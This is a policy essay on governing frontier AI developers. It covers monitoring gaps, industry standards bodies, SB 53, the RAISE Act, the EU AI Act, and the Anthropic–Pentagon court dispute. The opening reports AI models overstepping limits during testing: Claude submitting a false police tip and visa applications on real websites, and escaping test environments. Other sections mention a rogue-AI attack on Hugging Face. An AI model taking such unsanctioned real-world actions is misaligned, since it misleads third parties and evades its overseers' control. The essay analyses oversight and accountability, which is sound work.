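In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On October 9, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on other real websites.

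Anthropic's own monitoring had the best chance of catching the tip quickly. But Anthropic admitted in August that it had generally run only automated reviews of its evaluations, after the fact and on a sample of transcripts. Sampling catches repeated behavior more reliably than single events. If a company reviews a random 10% of its transcripts, it has an 88% chance of seeing behavior that appears in 20 transcripts, but only a 10% chance of seeing behavior that appears in one.

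In August Anthropic added a monitor that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets onto the internet, blocks the action and alerts a person. A monitor like that might have stopped the tip in July, unless Claude had permission to be online, in which case filling in a form might have looked normal. Anthropic also searched its recent evaluations for escapes, but only those of models it hadn't yet released. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so that search could easily have missed it.

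Embedded evaluators probably wouldn't have found the tip either. METR's team arrived in August to study something else, and a few people can't read everything that thousands of test runs produce. But they can ask about the system as a whole. An evaluator who had asked in the spring how many transcripts anyone reviewed would have discovered the gap before Claude visited the site. This is a good reason to let evaluators choose their own questions.

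An employee couldn't have reported the tip until somebody noticed it. After that, an employee unhappy with the delay could have called the police directly, but SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected them, because one false tip is far from a catastrophe. The law would be more useful to an employee who warned that Anthropic wasn't watching its agents closely enough, if they could show that this might lead to something much worse.

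The police had the tip from the first day but could not have known that it came from an AI model. Developers could easily fix this by attaching the company's name and a contact address to everything their test agents send to real websites. If Anthropic had done this, someone in Philadelphia could have complained to the company in July.

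## Industry bodies and laws that can impose penalties

An evaluator can find that an AI company has been careless, and an employee can reveal it, but neither can punish the company. In most dangerous industries, an industry-run body, a government agency, or the two together can impose penalties. These arrangements differ in who writes the rules, who has to follow them and who can punish a breach.

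| | Who writes the rules | Who must join | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The industry | Nobody | The industry body, usually by criticizing or expelling a member |
| Supervised self-regulation | The industry body, with a government agency's approval | Every company in the business, by law | The industry body, with an appeal to the agency |
| Statutory regulation | Legislators or an agency | Nobody joins, because the law applies to every company it describes | An agency or a court |

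For several years frontier AI had only self-regulation. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which shares research and safety practices but cannot fine anyone.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a stronger proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an American standards body that the industry would mostly pay for and the federal government would oversee. At first, developers would submit their models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger seemed great enough.

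People who rarely agree about AI liked the idea. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought it better than direct government control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood why the scheme would start out voluntary, but wanted a clear timetable for making it compulsory.

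The White House considered putting an AI safety organization under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and drafted an executive order. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards before the government got further involved.

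On September 15, OpenAI confirmed talks about forming an industry safety body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would set up the body without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and, as of late September, hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

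The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify outside auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself, since a small office in the Commerce Department already does some of that. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had specified its enforcement powers.

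Membership was also undecided, but 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be included in the first round of assessments. That is a serious gap, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. The candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, METR head Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, though the group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject as well as anyone, but both have potential conflicts of interest. METR might seek certification from the authority as an auditor, and Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, so either would have to give up the conflicting interest or stay out of many decisions.

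### Why brokers obey FINRA

The companies took their model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body, paid for by brokerage firms, that writes rules, examines firms and punishes those that break them. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades shares for the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm it expels is generally out of business. It can also bar individual brokers from the industry for life. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its punishments and can punish it for neglecting its job.

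In 2021 FINRA imposed its largest fine ever, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood for misleading customers and for system failures. The fine equaled about three weeks of Robinhood's 2020 revenue.

Critics still consider FINRA too lenient. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, who used to run its enforcement department, as saying that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules. FINRA can also label a firm "restricted" to protect investors from high-risk brokers. SLCG, a consulting firm, found that FINRA labeled no firms in the first year it had this power, though at least 13 seemed to qualify. So a body with compulsory membership, real fines and a federal supervisor may still go easy on the companies that fund it. The planned AI authority also has industry funding, but so far it lacks those three features.

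FINRA took a long time to get its powers. Brokers founded its predecessor in 1939 under a 1938 law, and Congress didn't require every firm to join such a body until 1983. That history supports Bengio's demand for a timetable, but it also suggests that a voluntary body can be a useful start, because legislators can later make its rules compulsory instead of writing them from scratch.

If Congress gives the authority real power, it will probably also have to provide for government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may use government power only under government supervision.

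### Why nuclear operators listen to INPO

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which cannot fine anyone, is a more encouraging precedent for the companies. American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include experts from other plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the reports confidential but tells the industry's chief executives how the plants compare, which embarrasses the heads of badly run plants in front of the people whose opinions matter most to them.

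The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that operators accepted this because they believed another serious accident anywhere could close the whole industry. Each therefore had a strong interest in how the others behaved. The industry's insurer also took INPO's grades into account.

Rees's best example shows the limits of embarrassment. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the chief executive and the president both left in 1988. INPO helped to remove a chief executive, which most of the mechanisms for AI companies have not done, but it did so after a government agency had closed the plant.

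| | FINRA | INPO | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly all brokers, by law | All American nuclear operators, in practice | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to begin with |
| Access | Can demand records and testimony | Regular visits to every plant | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | None, though insurers use its grades | None announced |
| Government agency behind it | SEC | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None |

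AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' fear, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them. But most American electric utilities in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so they could spend an extra year on safety without losing customers to another utility. An AI developer that did the same might lose customers, particularly if its competitor hadn't joined the industry body.

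Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point to other weaknesses. Without guaranteed access, an independent body could examine only what developers chose to show it. FINRA requires public representatives on its board to outnumber those from the industry, and an AI body would need a similar rule. Its technical job would also be harder than FINRA's, because an examiner can establish whether a broker stole from a client, but there is no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is.

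Their main recommendation is that AI companies' money should fund shared testing equipment, but not whoever decides what "safe" means. They compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers were the companies they rated. This seems right, but someone else would then have to fund the standards, and a Congress that hasn't set up the body may not want to pay for them either.

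### Whether the companies may agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accusing the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez competes with them, but the worry is reasonable, because three large companies could write standards that only large companies can afford to meet.

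Under antitrust law, it is fairly safe for AI developers to agree on how to test a model or report an accident, because courts recognize that common standards are often good for customers. Agreeing to delay new models is much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule against competitive bidding by engineers, who argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept the danger of competition itself as a defense. AI developers who agreed to slow down because competing to release models quickly is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

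Punishing outsiders would also be risky, for example if members who rent out computing power agreed to deny it to developers without a certificate. The New York Stock Exchange once made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Dallas dealer, without telling him why. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied, partly because no agency could review what the exchange had done. In 1975 the court allowed the exchange's members to fix commission rates, because the SEC had the power to supervise those rates.

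So the government supervision that is no longer in the plan would have helped the companies as well as the public. Without it, the authority's members may have to avoid the measures that would give it some force, including the coordinated slowdown Hassabis had in mind. Congress could fix this with a narrow exemption for safety agreements that an agency has approved.

### California's law

Legislators have been quicker than the industry to set penalties for breaking AI safety rules. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model before releasing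 it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*

A company can write almost anything it likes in its framework, but it must then do what it wrote. The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), allows a fine of up to $1 million for failing to comply with the company's own framework, or for missing or false reports. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened some of their promises even without the threat of a fine.

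An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further. According to the California State Assembly, it would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, required outside audits and created a state board to oversee developers. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe to act, but he wanted better evidence first.

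SB 53 is supposed to supply that evidence. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state lets companies design their own precautions because they know most about the technology, then checks their claims about those precautions. Two people who worked on that study have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The law's approach is close to accepting a small burden now to keep the option of acting later, but it works only if the companies' reports include the incidents that matter.

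The attack on Hugging Face was the first big test, and SB 53 didn't cover it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called this a mistake. The law defines a critical incident mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the attack hurt nobody, though it was an alarming warning of what might come. A law meant to gather early evidence should probably have a lower threshold for reporting than for punishment.

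### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature also started with a stronger bill. As first passed in June 2025, the RAISE Act would have barred some dangerous releases, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). CCIA, a technology trade group, objected to its fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment brought the act close to California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

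The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It no longer bars releases, and the maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York is also setting up an AI office in its Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. The office may matter more than the fines, because it will employ people whose whole job is to read the companies' reports.

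Dunne (2026) reports in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that Illinois is the only American state to require AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. If auditors apply a company's own framework as the standard, they could certify that it has faithfully followed a weak policy, though someone outside the company would at least have checked.

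### The European Union's AI Act

The EU imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test these models, protect them against theft, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine these providers since August 2, 2026. In late 2025, the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the act but did not propose changing these dates.

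The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also make a company restrict a model or take it off the European market. These powers come much closer to letting a regulator stop a release than anything in the American laws, although companies don't need the Commission's approval before a release, as they would under a licensing system.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
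|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | Similar, with faster incident reports | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with the new office overseeing developers | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
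| Power to stop a release | No | No | Not in advance, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn |
| Penalties for directors personally | No | No | No |

All three sets of fines fall on the company. A chief executive who ordered staff to ignore the company's safety framework would pay nothing under any of them unless the board deducted the fine from his bonus.

The EU's larger powers had been in force for only four months by December 2026, and the Commission may hesitate to use them against companies that European businesses rely on. It could also end up in a trade dispute with the United States.

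### Whether Congress will replace the state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, a power lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. President Trump has since ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws, though an executive order can't repeal them. Congress has not replaced them with a national law, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is on course to take effect.

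Trump's main complaint, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, is that companies will have to follow 50 different sets of rules. That would be a real burden for a small company, but it doesn't describe what has happened to frontier developers very well, because New York and Illinois largely built on California's law. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* suggests that the three states' laws could become a national standard in practice.

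A federal law could improve on the state laws, since it would apply nationwide and could include powers that no state has. It could also override the state laws and replace them with very little. The result depends on the wording, and a company that asks for "one national standard" could want either kind of law.

### How large the fines are

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $122 million a day. At that rate, it takes the company about 12 minutes to earn $1 million, the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. It takes about 36 minutes to earn $3 million, New York's fine for a repeat violation, and about six hours to earn the $30 million that New York's legislature originally wanted.

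The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a year's revenue, or about 11 days' worth. If Anthropic kept earning at the same rate for the rest of 2026, its revenue for the year would be about $44.3 billion. A 3% fine would then be $1.33 billion, more than the company's operating loss for the nine months. The law uses revenue from the financial year before the fine, so this figure applies to a fine in 2027. A fine in 2026 would be based on Anthropic's much smaller 2025 revenue.

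A fine deters a company if the expected cost of a violation is greater than what the company gains from it. If p is the chance of being caught and fined, F is the fine and G is the gain, this means

pF > G

Suppose that skipping a required risk assessment lets Anthropic release a model a week earlier, and that this adds 1% to the week's revenue, or about $8.5 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter the company even if it were certain to pay. A $1.33 billion fine would, as long as the chance of paying it was more than about 0.6%.

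California can fine a company for each violation, so 50 violations could cost $50 million, but it would take more than 1,300 violations to match the maximum fine under the EU AI Act. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, though. The largest fine under the EU's privacy law, €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023, was about 1% of Meta's annual revenue, although the law allowed up to 4%. Even a quarter of the AI Act's maximum would still be hundreds of times California's limit for a single violation.

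### Publicity, lawsuits and court orders

Defenders of the state laws can fairly reply that the fine isn't the main punishment. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, which the law firm Steptoe wrote for companies that have to comply, warns of lost goodwill among AI users as well as fines. A finding that a listed company worth $1.5 trillion had lied about safety could easily lower its share price by 1%, which would cost shareholders $15 billion.

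Research on other industries suggests that how much misconduct damages a company's reputation depends on who gets hurt. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found in 2008 that when American companies falsified their accounts, the damage to their reputations cost them about 7.5 times as much as all the legal penalties. But in an earlier study of companies that broke environmental laws, Karpoff and other colleagues found that the companies' market value fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties, with hardly any extra loss from damaged reputations. Investors and customers seem to care much less about a company that pollutes other people's environment than about one that cheats them.

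The worst AI risks are more like pollution than false accounts, because the harm falls largely on outsiders. Customers would probably leave a developer whose model leaked their files, but they might stay with one that failed to check whether its model could help someone make a weapon. Publicity is therefore likely to deter developers least where the danger to outsiders is greatest, and legal penalties are most needed there.

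Lawsuits can cost far more than the fines in SB 53. In mid-November 2026, California sued OpenAI, calling it a "public nuisance" and accusing it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). In its announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena in late September. The suit came about four months after the attack.

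Nuisance and deception claims don't depend on SB 53's definition of a critical incident. California's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, California courts counted some 240,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 each, and the company had to pay $302 million. OpenAI has far more users than Johnson & Johnson had mesh patients, but California would have to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people.

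A court can also order a company to stop causing a public nuisance. If California wins, a judge could in principle tell OpenAI how it must isolate and monitor the models it tests, which is more than SB 53 allows the state to demand. Such an order could be the most useful part of the case because it would apply during development, when the agents did their damage. OpenAI also couldn't just pay a fine and carry on, because a company that defies a court can face penalties that grow until it complies.

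Lawsuits have drawbacks too. They can take years, and they usually come after the harm is done. They also leave judges to work out technical rules that an expert agency would be better placed to write.

Legislators could deter the people who make the decisions by making some of the penalties personal. Since 2002 the chief executives of American listed companies have had to certify their financial reports, and one who knowingly signs a false report can go to prison. Legislators could easily add a similar requirement for a model's safety report to SB 53. Food law goes further, because prosecutors can charge a manager responsible for contaminated food without proving that he knew about it. Paul Kruse, who ran Blue Bell during a listeria outbreak in which three people died, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor in 2023 and had to pay a fine himself, though only $100,000.

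## Control by the state

A state regulates an AI company when it sets rules and punishes the company for breaking them. It controls the company when officials can decide what it builds, whom it serves or who runs it. A food inspector, for example, can close a bakery but can't tell it what to bake. In practice, regulation and control overlap, because officials with enough ways to hurt a company may get what they want without giving an order.

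### Buying and lending

The Pentagon was too small a customer of Anthropic to dictate much by leaving. Their July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 0.2% of what Anthropic was earning in 2026. The government has far more power if it can also make its other suppliers stop buying from the company, as the Pentagon tried to do in February 2026. The Constitution limits how officials use this power. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that they generally can't end a contract to punish the contractor's speech.

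Lending gives officials more control when a company is desperate. In March 2009, before the US government owned any shares in General Motors, the Obama administration made the company's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign as a condition of more aid. An AI developer that couldn't pay for its computing leases might be in a similar position.

### Emergency powers

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. A person who willfully refuses can go to prison for up to a year. The act also lets officials demand information from companies and gives some antitrust protection to voluntary agreements made for national defense.

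The act's power to force a company to change its product is less clear. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may normally reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's usual terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could have argued both points, because it had never sold the Pentagon a version of Claude without restrictions. In 2020 the government ordered General Motors to make ventilators, which the company had never made, but it had already volunteered to do so, and no court had to decide whether the act allowed the order.

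Presidents can't simply seize a company either. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress hadn't authorized the seizure.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreigners inside the United States. The second rule affects AI developers because many of their researchers are foreign. Congress has exempted most of these licensing decisions from the usual court review, so companies have few ways to challenge them. This helps explain why the controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 led so quickly to an agreement on safeguards.

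Export controls let officials block or delay a sale, but officials can choose a developer's directors or tell it what to train only as a condition of a license. The controls are also nearly useless once a company has published a model for anyone to download.

### Shares and full public ownership

The control a government gets from owning shares depends on the terms. In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. The golden share has almost no financial value but gives the government much more control than its Intel stake does. Giving the government 5% of OpenAI, as Altman has suggested, would therefore add little control unless the shares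 came with special rights.

A government that owned a developer outright could appoint its directors and stop its releases. Congress would have to authorize the purchase, and the Constitution requires fair compensation for the owners. Buying Anthropic would cost about $1.5 trillion, more than a fifth of annual federal spending. The researchers could still resign, as OpenAI's staff threatened to in 2023, leaving the government without the people it needs to run the company.

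### The two uses Anthropic refused

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved several of these powers. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision.

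In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that surveillance laws predated AI and didn't address what it could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

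The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, its research chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military could call them to request an exception. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. His doubts grew after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, and an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Michael feared the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

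On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the other as too important to do without.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, soon after Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, many times the value of its Pentagon contract.

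On March 3, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts (Anthropic, 2026). The morning after the Pentagon signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco entered final judgment for Anthropic on August 27, 2026, and canceled the designation before her (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

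| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military systems | Section 4713, on federal technology purchases |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to a fair process | Harmless, because Anthropic got a hearing later |
| Reason for the designation | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
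| Result | Designation canceled | Designation upheld |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges also read the same events differently. Lin relied on a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that the Pentagon hadn't called Anthropic untrustworthy until the argument became public.

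Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority's answer that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. This is a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but a worse one of why Hegseth told contractors to stop buying it for their own purposes. That wider ban, however, was before Judge Lin, not the appeals court.

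The judges also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to the military. Lin found that the company can't see, change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas replied that Anthropic trains its restrictions into the model, and that those restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things government users requested. The military would need new versions, so the company could keep shaping what the military received.

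The problem with this reasoning is that every developer shapes its models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black box. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforced its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

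In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. CCIA, speaking for technology suppliers, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what might count as a risk.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that the Pentagon skipped the required notice, and that foreign terrorist organizations get more procedural protection. It also repeats its claim of retaliation. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed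 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether a company may limit its government

Neither court said that the government could make Anthropic sell Claude without restrictions, or that the government had to buy it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon but accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming essential to the military while keeping control over lawful uses. The dispute is therefore about what the government may do to a company after it refuses.

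Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is better justified than its limit on surveillance. The weapons limit is mostly a warning about the product, like an aircraft maker saying that its plane isn't safe in a storm, and the maker knows more about this than the customer does. The surveillance limit is closer to a political judgment. If the law lets officials do too much with Americans' data, the normal remedy is for Congress to change it, so Hegseth had a point when he complained about "unelected tech executives".

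But Congress hadn't told Hegseth to demand "all lawful uses" either. He had put the term into AI contracts by memo, and if a company declines it, the government can buy from someone else. The restriction would be much more troubling if Anthropic were the only supplier, because its refusal would then work as a veto. In February Hegseth told Amodei that he had many others to choose from, which weakens the case for doing anything more than switching suppliers.

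### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has taken a softer approach to AI developers' safety practices. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In October, the White House launched the Super Intelligence Force to carry it out. The Force's head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own standards body, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

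The tone changed within days. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website during testing, 19 of them in August. None went any further. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported on October 9 that the administration would require companies to report such incidents and repair the harm. The Force said in a statement quoted by VandeHei and Allen that this process "is not optional".

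Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcing the requirement. A presidential task force can direct federal agencies, but it can command a private company only if a law authorizes it to. Congress has passed no general law requiring AI developers to report incidents, and the director of national intelligence coordinates spy agencies rather than businesses.

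Among existing laws, the government's best candidate for authority is the Defense Production Act, which gives it power to demand information. President Biden used the act in a 2023 order that made developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but he could issue a similar one. Government contracts can also require reports, but only from companies that hold them. The SEC makes listed companies disclose serious cybersecurity incidents, but a model filling in a visa form would rarely be serious enough to matter to investors.

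Companies will probably report anyway, because the government can investigate them, deny them export licenses or cancel their contracts, and they have all seen what happened to Anthropic. But when a duty rests on fear of officials, nobody can say exactly what it covers or appeal against it. It could also disappear if the president loses interest. Stan (2026) reports that the Force started work with a 120-day deadline, so a firmer legal basis might emerge early in 2027.

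### How China controls its AI companies

China's leading AI developers are mostly private, but Chinese officials have more control over them than American officials have over American developers. Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that ownership is a poor guide to state control in China, because private companies also depend on officials' goodwill for licenses, credit and protection.

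China's control over AI companies is partly formal. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. A 2024 technical standard calls for testing a model on at least 500 questions that it should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The National Intelligence Law also obliges organizations to cooperate with intelligence work. A Chinese developer would have little legal ground to refuse the uses that Anthropic refused.

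The state can also buy a small stake that carries disproportionate rights. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors.

Informal pressure from the state may matter more, and voting rights didn't protect Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, from it. In October 2020 he criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they had stopped the $37 billion stock market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Alibaba paid a $2.8 billion antitrust fine the next year, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant.

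Officials don't use this power consistently. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes Chinese technology regulation as swinging between leniency and crackdowns as agencies respond to signals from the top. Beijing also needs its developers to compete with American ones, so it has a reason not to burden them too heavily. The main difference from the United States is that a company in China can't count on an independent court. In the United States, Anthropic got a judge to cancel an order from the defense secretary while American forces were at war. The Chinese public also can't vote out the officials who control the companies, so strong control over the developers doesn't make anyone accountable to their users.

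### For and against public ownership

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would eventually take charge of the most advanced AI, much as it had with the atomic bomb. He thought that startups couldn't protect such technology from foreign spies, and that something so powerful should be under a chain of command overseen by Congress and the courts. A public owner could also delay a dangerous model without worrying about its share price.

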